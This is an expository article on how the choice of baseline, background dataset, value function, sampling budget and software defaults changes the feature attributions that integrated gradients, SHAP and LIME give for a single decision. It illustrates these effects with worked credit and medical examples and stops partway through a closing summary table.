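# How baselines, sampling noise and other settings change one attribution method's explanation of a single decision

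## How attribution methods work and which settings they need

An attribution method computes a number for each input feature of a machine-learning model, measuring how much that feature contributed to one output of the model. The list of these numbers is called an attribution. Lenders, hospitals and public agencies use attributions to justify individual decisions and guide human reviewers, because the models are usually too complex for people to see the reasons directly. Integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME are among the best-known methods. All of them need choices that neither the model nor the input supplies, such as a reference input or the number of random samples. These choices are the method's settings, even when the user keeps the defaults.

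Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, describe a loan applicant, Alice, whom a credit-risk model rejects with high confidence. The example comes from German Credit, a public dataset of about a thousand loan records, and the model is a neural network for tabular data. One run of SHAP ranks the credit amount, her existing credit lines and the loan's duration as the top three features. Another run on the same trained model and record, differing only in SHAP's random sampling, ranks savings, checking account status and credit history as the top three. Someone who read only the first list might ask for a smaller, shorter loan, while someone who read only the second might build up savings.

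Hwang and colleagues distinguish variation in one method's explanations from two other problems. One is disagreement between methods, such as when SHAP and LIME explain the same decision differently. The other is model multiplicity, where retraining produces a model of similar accuracy that treats individual cases differently. Alice's case involves neither, because the same method explained the same model both times.

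### Integrated gradients

Every attribution makes a comparison, even if only implicitly. In a linear model, $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_d x_d$, the obvious score for feature $i$ is the product $\beta_i x_i$. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, note that this product implicitly compares the feature's value with $x_i = 0$.

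In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define attribution relative to a baseline. For a model $F$ with $n$ inputs, an attribution at the input $x$ relative to a baseline $x'$ is a vector $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$. They reason that people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare it with what would have happened without the cause, and the baseline represents the absence of the cause.

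Their method builds on the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a feature moves slightly. The gradient at the input alone is not enough, and they show why with a model of one feature. Its output rises in step with the feature from 0 to 1 and stays flat at 1 from then on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the feature would get no credit, although the output is 1 there and 0 at the baseline $x' = 0$. Integrated gradients avoids this by collecting gradients along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input:

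$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average gradient along the line, and the factor in front is the change in feature $i$ from the baseline to the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the rest, so the average is 1/2. The feature changes by 2, so the attribution is 1. This equals the rise in the output because, for any baseline, the attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property known as completeness.

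A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of points. With three equally spaced points, at 2/3, 4/3 and 2, only the point at 2/3 lies on the slope, so the attribution is 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 instead of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking for such errors using completeness, and adding steps if the attributions don't sum to the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline. In their experience, 20 to 300 steps were enough to bring the sum within 5% of that difference, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation model.

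The user therefore has to choose a baseline, the number of steps, a rule for placing the steps, and which model output to explain. Sundararajan and colleagues advise a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image for an image classifier. Captum is a common implementation for PyTorch models, and according to its documentation page *Integrated Gradients*, it uses zero for every feature if the user passes no baseline. In a table of raw loan records, that baseline is an applicant with an age of zero and a requested loan of zero, but in a standardised table, where each column's mean has been subtracted, it is the average applicant.

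Captum uses 50 steps and places them by Gauss-Legendre quadrature, which spaces and weights the points unevenly so that a smooth function needs few of them. It returns the completeness gap, or "convergence delta", only on request. Seldon's *integrated gradients* page lists the same step count and quadrature rule for Keras models.

The procedure is deterministic if the baseline is fixed. It becomes random if the user averages over several baselines drawn from a distribution, an option that *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) describes in detail. The distribution and the number of draws are then settings too.

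### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint gain among the players who produced it. Chen and colleagues illustrate them with a company whose profit $v(S)$ depends on the set $S$ of employees who turn up for work. An employee's marginal contribution to a group is the profit with that employee minus the profit without. The Shapley value is a weighted average of this difference over every group the employee could join:

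$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $D$ is the set of all $d$ players. The weights have a simple reading. Let the players arrive one at a time, in every possible order, and count how often player $i$ finds exactly the group $S$ already there.

When the method explains a model, features take the place of employees, and a coalition is a subset of features that keep their values from the explained input. Hwang and colleagues use the example of an applicant with a good payment history, low savings and a large loan. The Shapley value of payment history is a weighted average of what it adds to four coalitions: the empty one (weight 1/3), savings alone (1/6), loan size alone (1/6), and savings and loan size together (1/3).

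The trouble is that a credit model cannot run on savings alone. It needs a value for every feature, so the value function $v$ has to include a rule for the absent ones. SHAP's usual rule is to borrow from a background dataset. For the coalition that contains only savings, the program keeps the applicant's low savings, copies payment history and loan size from a background record, and runs the model on this hybrid applicant. It repeats this with the other background records and averages the outputs. In symbols,

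$$v_x(S) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}_{bg}}\big[f(x_S, Z_{\bar S})\big]$$

where $x_S$ holds the applicant's values for the features in $S$, and $Z_{\bar S}$ holds a background record's values for all the others. The attributions add up to the model's output for the applicant minus its average output over the background dataset.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) originally defined SHAP values through a conditional expectation, the average output among inputs that share the coalition's values. With low savings in the coalition, the borrowed payment histories would come only from people who also have low savings. Such averages are hard to compute, so Lundberg and Lee approximated them by treating the features as independent, which lets the payment histories come from anybody. As a further shortcut, they ran the model once on a record whose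 absent features hold their average values, which assumes the model is linear. Chen and colleagues treat these rules as defining different quantities: conditional Shapley values, marginal Shapley values (borrowing from anybody), and baseline Shapley values (using a single stand-in record).

Even with the value function settled, the sum is long. A model with $d$ features has $2^d$ coalitions, which makes 65,536 for the 16 features of German Credit, and each coalition needs a model run for every background record. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose estimator that Lundberg and Lee proposed, turns the problem into a regression. It codes each coalition as a row of ones and zeros and fits a linear function to the coalition values, with the weight

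$$\pi(S) = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d - |S|)}$$

Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression with these weights over all coalitions returns exactly the Shapley values. Very small and very large coalitions get the most weight. With 16 features, a coalition of one feature has a weight of 1/16, and a coalition of eight has a weight of about 0.00002. The empty and the full coalition have infinite weight, which forces the attributions to add up correctly. If the program evaluates only a random selection of coalitions, the coefficients are estimates of the Shapley values.

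The SHAP library's KernelExplainer requires a background dataset. The documentation suggests using the whole training set for small problems and, for larger ones, either a single reference record or a k-means summary, which replaces the data with a few cluster centres. By default, KernelExplainer re-evaluates the model up to $2d + 2{,}048$ times for $d$ features. This is enough to cover every coalition of 11 or fewer features, but at most 2,080 of the 65,536 coalitions of 16 features. Since version 0.47.0, released in March 2025 according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), it also selects the top ten features by default, so explanations of models with more than ten features leave some out.

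By default, SHAP's Independent masker, which fills in absent features in tabular data, keeps at most 100 background records and subsamples any larger set, according to the SHAP documentation. A user who passes it 5,000 training records therefore gets an explanation relative to only 100 of them. Version 0.52.0, released in May 2026, added a log message for when this happens.

For models made of decision trees, the library has a separate program, TreeExplainer, which computes exact values and so needs no sampling budget. It still needs a value function, and according to the SHAP documentation, the choice depends on whether the user supplies a background dataset. With one, the program fills absent features from that data. Without one, it follows the branches of the trees and uses counts of the training examples that reached each leaf. TreeExplainer also explains the model's raw output by default.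 For a binary classifier in XGBoost, a popular tree program, that output is the log-odds, not the probability, whereas KernelExplainer explains whatever number the model function returns. Defaults also differ between languages. The R function kernelshap, according to RDocumentation, draws 200 background rows at random if the user specifies none.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) does not divide the output among the features. It imitates the model near the explained input with a second model that is simple enough to read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it, and Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, survey the many variants since. The basic procedure has four steps:

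1. The program breaks the explained input $x$ into components that a person can understand, such as the words of a text, the patches of an image or the columns of a table.
2. It generates $N$ perturbed samples. Each sample $z$ is a complete input that the model can process, and a companion vector $z'$ of ones and zeros records which components still match the explained input.
3. It runs the model $f$ on every $z$ and gives each result a weight that falls with distance from $x$, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance measure and $\sigma$ is the kernel width.
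4. It fits a surrogate model $g$, a weighted linear regression on the vectors $z'$, and returns the coefficients as the attribution.

The regression looks for the $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to cap the number of components in the explanation, since a list of several hundred coefficients would be no easier to read than the original model.

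LIME has more settings than the other methods, but for tables the software has defaults for nearly all of them. The LIME documentation lists 5,000 perturbed samples, a Euclidean distance, and a kernel width of 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, which is 3 for a table of 16 columns. The software divides each numerical feature into quartiles, so the explanation refers to a range, such as "age between 33 and 42", rather than the exact value. It reports at most ten features and uses ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, as the surrogate model.

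By default, LIME draws numerical values from a normal distribution around the mean of the training data, but the user can choose to centre them on the input being explained. LIME also sets no random seed by default, so two calls in a row will usually return different numbers. The defaults for images are different and include 1,000 perturbed samples and a kernel width of 0.25.

### Target and estimate

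Chen and colleagues trace the complexity of Shapley explanations to two sources: how to remove a feature, and how to compute the result in a reasonable time. A similar division works for all three methods. Hold the model, the input and the method fixed, and let $s$ stand for the settings that define what the method computes. The target $\phi(s)$ is the attribution that the method would return at those settings with unlimited computation. The user actually receives an estimate,

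$$\hat\phi = \phi(s) + e$$

whose error $e$ depends on the budget (the number of steps, coalitions or perturbed samples) and, where there is random sampling, on the seed. Two explanations of the same decision then differ by

$$\hat\phi_1 - \hat\phi_2 = \big[\phi(s_1) - \phi(s_2)\big] + \big[e_1 - e_2\big]$$

A larger budget shrinks the errors, at a rate that depends on the method, but does not change the difference between the targets, $\phi(s_1) - \phi(s_2)$. The one-feature model from the account of integrated gradients shows both kinds of difference. With the baseline at 0, the target is 1. Three steps give an estimate of 2/3, and more steps remove the error. With the baseline at 1, the model is flat all the way to the input, so the target is 0 however many steps are used.

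| Method | Settings that change the target | Settings that change only the error | Settings that do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Baseline; output explained | Number of steps; integration rule | Baselines drawn at random |
| SHAP | Rule for absent features; background dataset chosen by hand or summarised by k-means; cap on the number of features; output scale | Number of coalitions; seed for drawing coalitions | Background dataset drawn at random |
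| LIME | Kernel width; distance measure; discretization; centre of the perturbed samples; cap on the number of features | Number of perturbed samples; seed; strength of the ridge penalty | |

LIME's ridge penalty is also a source of error, but its effect shrinks as samples are added, because the loss is a sum over the samples while the penalty's strength is fixed.

Fixing the random seed makes an explanation repeatable because the error $e$ is then the same every time, but it does not make the error smaller. Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise, reasoning that distant samples get little weight. Their claim is about $e$, so even if it holds, changing the kernel width can still change the target.

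A randomly drawn background dataset is hard to classify because it can either define the values being estimated or serve as a sample for estimating them. Suppose a program draws 100 records from a training set of 50,000. Those records define a value function, and another 100 would define a slightly different one, so changing the seed changes the values being estimated. But a user who wants the attribution relative to the whole training set can treat the 100 records as a sample, in which case the difference between draws is an error that shrinks as the sample grows. Hwang and colleagues allow for both readings. They treat randomly drawn rows as a way to approximate the Shapley values for the full training data, but k-means centres as defining a separate target.

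Evaluating more coalitions with the same 100 records therefore brings the estimate closer to the target for those records, but not necessarily to the target for the training set. In the reruns by Hwang and colleagues, each new seed draws a new background dataset, so Alice's two lists might have differed even if the program had evaluated every coalition.

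## The mathematics of the baseline and the background dataset

The baseline and the background dataset help define the quantity being estimated, so taking more samples or integration steps cannot correct a bad choice of either. Integrated gradients has one built-in check, completeness, but it holds for every baseline and so cannot detect a bad one. The baseline has to be chosen on other grounds.

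### Completeness and its limits

The proof is short. Let $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the model's output at a point on the line from the baseline to the input. By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns the left side into $F(x) - F(x')$ and the right side into the sum of the attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues require only that the model be differentiable almost everywhere, as ordinary neural networks are, and the result holds for any baseline $x'$. Shapley values instead add up because, when features join one at a time, the changes in the value function always sum to $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$, whatever rule $v$ uses for absent features. A small completeness gap is therefore evidence that the program took enough integration steps, not that the baseline was a good choice.

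An applicant's risk score is $4u + 3d$, where $u$ is the share of their credit limit in use and $d$ is their debt as a fraction of annual income (not the number of features). The applicant has $u = 0.9$ and $d = 1$, so the score is 6.6. In a linear model, integrated gradients and single-baseline Shapley values both equal the feature's coefficient times its value minus its baseline value, $\text{coefficient} \times (\text{value} - \text{baseline})$, so there is no approximation error.

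| Baseline $(u, d)$ | Score at baseline | Attribution of credit use | Attribution of debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.5) | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| (0.6, 0.1) | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The order of the two features reverses, even though both baselines have the same score and both explanations are exact and satisfy completeness. Every other point with $4u + 3d = 2.7$ also has this score. If neither feature can be negative, the attribution of credit use rises along that line from 0.9 to 3.6, while the attribution of debt falls from 3.0 to 0.3. An analyst who wanted either feature to come first could find a suitable baseline, and the completeness check would not reveal that they had done so.

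In a linear model, at least, each attribution depends only on that feature's own baseline value. This is no longer true once features interact. Take $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, each feature gets 0.5. Now move the baseline of $x_1$ to 0.5 and leave that of $x_2$ at 0. The gradient with respect to $x_2$ is the current value of $x_1$, which now rises from 0.5 to 1 along the line and averages 0.75. Since $x_2$ still changes by 1, its attribution rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and that of $x_1$ falls to 0.25. For a general baseline $(a, b)$, the two attributions are

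$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \frac{(1-a)(1+b)}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = \frac{(1-b)(1+a)}{2}$$

and single-baseline Shapley values happen to give the same numbers for this model. The output is 0 at both baselines, so again the total is unchanged. The consequence is awkward for anyone who has to justify an explanation: defending the baseline value of one feature is not enough to defend that feature's attribution.

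Adding more axioms doesn't help choose the baseline either. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) proved in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies one list of axioms, and that the single-baseline Shapley value is the only method that satisfies a slightly different list. Both lists include the dummy axiom (a feature that the model does not use gets zero) and affine scale invariance (changing units in the model, the input and the baseline together does not change the attributions). But both theorems take the baseline $x'$ as given, so they narrow down only the choice of method.

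### Features that equal their baseline

Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by $x_i - x'_i$, so a feature that equals its baseline value gets zero attribution, however much the model depends on it. Single-baseline Shapley values also give it zero, because replacing a value with an identical one doesn't change the input. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, by Pascal Sturmfels, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, illustrates this with a photograph of a killer whale. With a black image as the baseline, the attributions for an image classifier miss the black parts of the whale. With a baseline of another colour, they miss the parts of the image that match that colour instead.

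Their medical example is more troubling. Suppose a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's record shows a blood sugar of 0. With a baseline of zeros, blood sugar receives no attribution for the high-risk prediction, even though a level of 0 would be fatal.

Sturmfels and colleagues point out that a baseline is also meant to ensure that a feature at its baseline value gets no attribution. If the baseline represents absence, that feature is absent and should get none. This causes problems when the number used to represent absence has a meaning of its own. Zero is a common choice because it is convenient, but it can mean a fatal blood sugar level, a black pixel or an arbitrary category code.

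Chen and colleagues note that, with a zero baseline, attributions can depend on how a category is coded. Suppose a linear model has a coefficient of $\beta$ on gender, coded 1 for women and 0 for men. A woman's gender then gets an attribution of $\beta$. If the programmer swaps the codes, the coefficient becomes $-\beta$, the intercept rises by $\beta$, and every prediction stays the same. But the woman's code is now 0, so her gender gets an attribution of 0. With the dataset's mean as the baseline, her gender gets $\beta(1 - p)$ under both codings, where $p$ is the share of records that belong to women. This baseline, however, gives 0 to any feature at its mean value. In their example, a person of exactly average height and weight gets 0 for both.

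*The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker et al., 2017) generalises the coding problem to neural networks. A neuron in the first layer computes $w^\top x + b$. Adding a constant vector $m$ to every input and replacing the bias $b$ with $b - w^\top m$ leaves this value unchanged, so the rest of the network also computes the same values as before. The two networks have identical weights, outputs and gradients, and differ only in how they encode the data.

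The experiment used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. One network received pixels between 0 and 1, and the other received pixels between −1 and 0, with the bias adjusted to match. Both reached an accuracy of 98.3%. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients produced different attributions for the two networks, because the zero image is all black in the first encoding and all white in the second. When Kindermans and colleagues used the darkest pixel value in the data as the baseline, the attributions were identical, because that value shifts with the data. This fix failed when the shift varied from pixel to pixel. They added a checkered pattern to every image, and the pattern appeared in the attributions.

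Kindermans and colleagues take these results as evidence that such methods are unreliable, but a narrower conclusion seems fairer. If the user shifts the baseline along with the data, the difference $(x + m) - (x' + m)$ equals $x - x'$, and the attributions agree for every shift, including the checkered one. So the results count against choosing a baseline without considering what its numbers mean. Software defaults are chosen this way, and standardising a table of loan records shifts every column much as $m$ does here.

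### Rules for choosing a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a near-zero output because the attributions then add up to roughly the output being explained, and the reader can ignore the baseline. This condition is weak, as the examples above show. In the product model, the baselines (0, 0) and (0.5, 0) both have an output of exactly zero but give different attributions. The condition also depends on the output scale. In a model of loan default, an output of zero means certain repayment on the probability scale but a 50% chance of default on the log-odds scale.

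Their second condition is that the baseline carry no signal, because a near-zero output is not enough. For example, a tiny, carefully chosen perturbation to a photograph of a microscope can produce an adversarial image that scores zero for "elephant". That image would pass the near-zero test, but its peculiarities would affect the attributions.

This condition is hard to apply to photographs. A black image and an image of random noise both meet it, and Sundararajan and colleagues prefer black partly because it may give cleaner pictures of edges. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, object that both are outliers, unlike the images on which the model was trained. They doubt that any single baseline can suit all inputs and also stay close to the data. The condition is even harder to apply to tables.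 An applicant with no income, debts or accounts is unusual, and a model may well give such a person a very high or very low score.

Sturmfels and colleagues go through several other baselines for images, and each one solves a problem and creates another:

- The image farthest from the input, within the valid range of pixel values, has no blind spot. But it contains a lot of information about the input, so it doesn't represent absence.
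- A blurred copy of the input looks like missing information to a human. But it favours pixels that differ from their neighbours, since blurring hardly changes the others.
- Random noise is not tied to one colour, but some of its pixels will match the input by chance.

They also ranked pixels by attribution for 1,000 correctly classified images and measured how fast the model's output fell as they removed the top-ranked ones. Baselines drawn from the training data or from uniform noise did well. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that a baseline's score depends partly on how closely it resembles the test's method of removing pixels. The article does not name a best baseline.

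### Averaging over many baselines

If every single baseline has a blind spot, one remedy is to use many. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, call this expected gradients:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathcal{D},\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

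The program repeatedly draws a baseline $x'$ from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and a random position $\alpha$ on the line from the baseline to the input, then computes one gradient there. Sampling both together averages over baselines and along each line at once, so the program doesn't need a separate integral for each baseline. The attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over $\mathcal{D}$. A black pixel can now receive a nonzero attribution, because most baseline images have a different colour at that pixel.

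Erion and colleagues compared the method with integrated gradients on 18 benchmark scores, using synthetic data with correlated features. The method scored better on 17, but the margins were small, such as 3.73 against 3.67 on one typical score. The benchmark hides features by replacing them with their means, resampled values or imputed values. All three replacements use the data distribution to define a feature's absence, so the benchmark may favour a method that does the same.

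Averaging attributions over several baselines can give a different result from using the average baseline. Let a patient's risk be $s^2$, where $s$ is the distance of blood sugar from its normal level, and suppose half of the reference patients have $s = 1$ and half have $s = -1$. The average baseline is $s = 0$, so a patient with normal blood sugar gets an attribution of 0. But compared with each reference patient separately, normal blood sugar changes the risk from 1 to 0, so the averaged attribution is −1. The averaged attribution is more informative because normal blood sugar does set this patient apart from the reference patients. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that, for SHAP, the Shapley values relative to a background dataset are the average of the values computed with each background record as the baseline. For a linear model, using the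 average baseline gives the same result as averaging over baselines, so a feature whose value equals the background mean still gets an attribution of 0.

Expected gradients replaces the choice of a baseline, which integrated gradients requires, with the choice of a distribution. Erion and colleagues describe this less accurately as eliminating a choice. In the credit example, suppose a share $w$ of the reference applicants are at (0.3, 0.5) and the rest are at (0.6, 0.1). Credit use then gets an attribution of $1.2 + 1.2w$ and debt gets $2.7 - 1.2w$. Credit use comes first if $w$ is above 62.5%, and debt comes first if it is below. The order of the reasons therefore depends on the mix of people in the reference data, which is why the choice of comparison group matters so much in lending.

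### A reference prediction instead of a reference input

Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, propose defining absence by the model's output. They explain an image classifier's prediction relative to one that gives every class the same probability, so the user doesn't have to decide what an empty image looks like.

The method connects this reference to the image through the geometry of probability distributions. The square roots of the class probabilities form a vector of length 1, so each prediction corresponds to a point on a sphere, and the shortest path between two predictions is an arc of a great circle. The program marks waypoints along the arc from the model's actual prediction to the undecided one. Starting with the image being explained, it alters the pixels step by step so that the prediction follows the waypoints, and it adds up the gradients of the predicted class's score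 along the way. The final image serves as the baseline, so nobody chooses the baseline directly.

Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on six image classifiers, using several scores. One of them, insertion, starts from a blurred image, restores the pixels in order of attribution, and gives higher scores to methods that bring the model's confidence back quickly. Another, magnitude-aligned insertion, also measures how well the sizes of the attributions match the gains in confidence. On the magnitude-aligned score, FRInGe had the highest average for five of the six classifiers. For Inception-v3 it scored 0.761, compared with 0.673 for integrated gradients and 0.735 for BlurIG, a variant that follows a path of progressively blurred images. But on plain insertion BlurIG led with 0.758, against 0.709 for FRInGe. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that BlurIG may benefit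 from a test that also uses blurring, a problem Sturmfels and colleagues also met.

FRInGe makes the baseline easier to justify but does not fully settle the choice, because many inputs generally lead to the same prediction, as the line of baselines with a score of 2.7 showed. In a two-class credit model, every applicant on the decision boundary gets an undecided prediction. Which of these inputs the algorithm reaches depends on its route, so part of the choice remains in the search settings: a limit on the change in the prediction per step, a limit on the change in the pixels, a damping term and two smoothing weights. In the paper's sensitivity tests, performance depended most on the pixel limit and the smoothing. The search may also stop before it reaches the undecided prediction, and completeness then holds relative to the image where it stopped. So far the evidence covers only images,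 and Martino and Tschiatschek say that other uses would need their own smoothing terms and separate validation.

### Three value functions for SHAP

The same problem arises in SHAP when it fills in absent features. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution. The baseline rule takes the absent features' values from a single record, the marginal (or interventional) rule takes them from any background record, and the conditional rule takes them only from records that share the known values.

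The interventional and conditional versions are certain to agree only if the features are independent. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference with two features that always match. To make the example concrete, let $x_1 = 1$ if an applicant missed a payment last year, and let $x_2 = 1$ if the lender sent a reminder letter. Half of the applicants in the data missed a payment and were sent a letter, and the other half did not miss a payment and were not sent one. The model is $f = x_1$, so it ignores the letter. The decision being explained is for an applicant in the first half.

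| | Single baseline (0, 0) | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value with nothing known | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Value with the missed payment known | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value with the letter known | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Value with both known | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Attribution of the missed payment** | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| **Attribution of the letter** | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

Each attribution is the average of what the feature adds on its own and what it adds when the other feature is already known. The interventional and conditional columns differ only in the expected output when just the letter is known. Under the conditional rule, the letter implies a missed payment, so the expected output is 1. The interventional rule pairs the letter with payment records from the whole dataset, half of which are clean.

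Janzing and colleagues argue on causal grounds that the interventional rule is right. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers fed into a program. The numbers cause the program's output, whatever the causal relations among the characteristics themselves. To find the effect of one number, one should therefore set it by hand and leave the distribution of the others unchanged, which is what the interventional average does. On this argument, Lundberg and Lee's shortcut of treating features as independent was the right method, and later efforts to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates were a mistake. The paper's numerical evidence adds little, because it measures errors against the formula $\beta_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$ for linear models, which is the interventional answer. Conditional values were therefore bound to look worse whenever the features were correlated.

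Sundararajan and Najmi object to conditional values on different grounds. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. The conditional values were nonzero for the other seven too. An auditor checking that a model ignores a feature could wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

Sundararajan and Najmi also found a practical problem with conditional explanations. If every value in the explained record is unique in the training data, as often happens with continuous measurements, knowing any one feature identifies the record, so whichever feature comes first gets all the credit. Averaged over all orders, every feature gets the same attribution, whatever the model does. A tiny amount of noise in the data is enough to cause this. Conditioning on similar values instead of identical ones avoids the problem, but it requires a model of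 the data with its own settings, such as how similar the values must be. When they counted values within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations as matching, the two choices gave different attributions.

They prefer a single baseline, chosen to fit the purpose of the explanation. The blind spot is useful here because if the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age gets zero attribution, and the explanation covers only what the applicant can change. If no baseline stands out, they suggest averaging over random ones.

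Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that no single rule is best in general. They consider the linear model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at the point (1, 1, 1), with every feature averaging zero. The interventional attributions are 1, 2 and 3. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$, the conditional attributions are 1, $2 + \rho/2$ and $3 - \rho/2$, so a strong positive correlation moves the attributions of $x_2$ and $x_3$ towards 2.5. Whether this sharing is a fault depends on what the reader wants to learn.

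They tested this in two settings. The first used a logistic regression that predicts default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by attribution, then set the top features to their average values one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional attribution is how much the log-odds fall when that feature is set to its mean. The test does show that the attribution is useful for predicting how the model will respond to an edited application, though a real applicant may be unable to change one feature without changing others.

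The second application was a search for genes that influence the response to a cancer drug. The researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes, picked 40 at random as the true causes, and simulated the response. The model was a lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional attributions recovered more of the true causes than ranking by interventional ones, because a dropped gene could still get credit through its correlation with a kept one. In the same paper, an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated features, gave better interventional rankings than the lasso, so biologists could change the model and keep the interventional rule.

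The strongest case for conditional values is that the interventional rule runs the model on hybrid records that match no real applicant, in this case people who got a reminder letter without missing a payment. The models $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$ agree on every applicant in the data. Replacing $f$ with $g$ moves all the interventional credit from the missed payment to the letter, while the conditional attributions stay at 1/4 each. So the dispute is partly about whether $f$ and $g$ are the same model. They are clearly different to someone inspecting the software, and the difference will matter if the lender changes its policy on letters, but they are the same to someone studying how decisions are distributed across the present population.

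*InstaSHAP* (2025) uses only conditional values, arguing that the alternatives overemphasise the model's algebra at the expense of the data's statistics. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) adds that being "true to the model" removes the model from the context in which people use it, which is unhelpful for judging its effect on them. If a lender deliberately leaves a characteristic out of its model, interventional attributions for that characteristic are zero by construction. Chen, Janizek and colleagues note that conditional attributions can reveal that the model depends on it indirectly, through correlated features. In their data on 25,535 Americans, body mass index received conditional credit in a model of five-year mortality that did not use it. Sundararajan and Najmi regard the same behaviour as a defect. Each view is right for the question it addresses, but a nonzero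 conditional value alone can't show whether the model uses a feature directly or through a substitute.

### TreeSHAP's two modes

TreeSHAP, the algorithm behind TreeExplainer, computes interventional values if the user supplies a background dataset. Without one, it runs in path-dependent mode, where it follows both branches at a split on an absent feature and weights each branch by the number of training records that went down it.

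The path-dependent mode was meant to estimate conditional values. But *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) finds that the branch weights implicitly assume the features used for splitting are independent of the remaining ones. According to *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023), the resulting values match neither the conditional nor the interventional ones, and depend on the tree's structure as well as its predictions.

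A small example shows how. A model outputs 1 if an applicant has both missed a payment and run up a high debt, and 0 otherwise. Of 100 training records, 45 have both problems, 45 have neither, and there are five with each problem alone. The model and the data treat the two problems symmetrically, and the interventional and conditional rules both give each one 0.275 for an applicant who has both. Now suppose the tree checks payments first, and checks debt only if there was a missed payment. The path-dependent values are as follows:

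- With nothing known, the value is 0.45, the share of training records that reach the output 1.
- With only the missed payment known, it is 0.9, because 45 of the 50 records in that branch have a high debt.
- With only the debt known, it is 0.5, because half of all records take the missed-payment branch, and from there a high debt leads to 1.
- With both known, it is 1.

The missed payment therefore gets 0.475 and the debt gets 0.075. A tree that checks debt first matches this tree's prediction for every possible applicant, but the two attributions are swapped. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives a more extreme example, in which two trees make identical predictions but the same feature gets a positive attribution in one and a negative attribution in the other.

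Sundararajan and colleagues' axiom of implementation invariance requires two models with the same output for every input to get the same attributions. The path-dependent mode violates this axiom because its attributions can depend on the order of the splits, which may be an accident of training. That makes the mode hard to defend for explaining a decision to the person it affects. The interventional mode doesn't have this problem, but its user has to choose and justify a background dataset.

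### Which question each choice answers

Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. The practical response is to start with a question and pick the reference that fits it.

| Choice | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single baseline | Why does the output for this input differ from the output for that particular input? | Gives zero to any feature that equals its baseline value |
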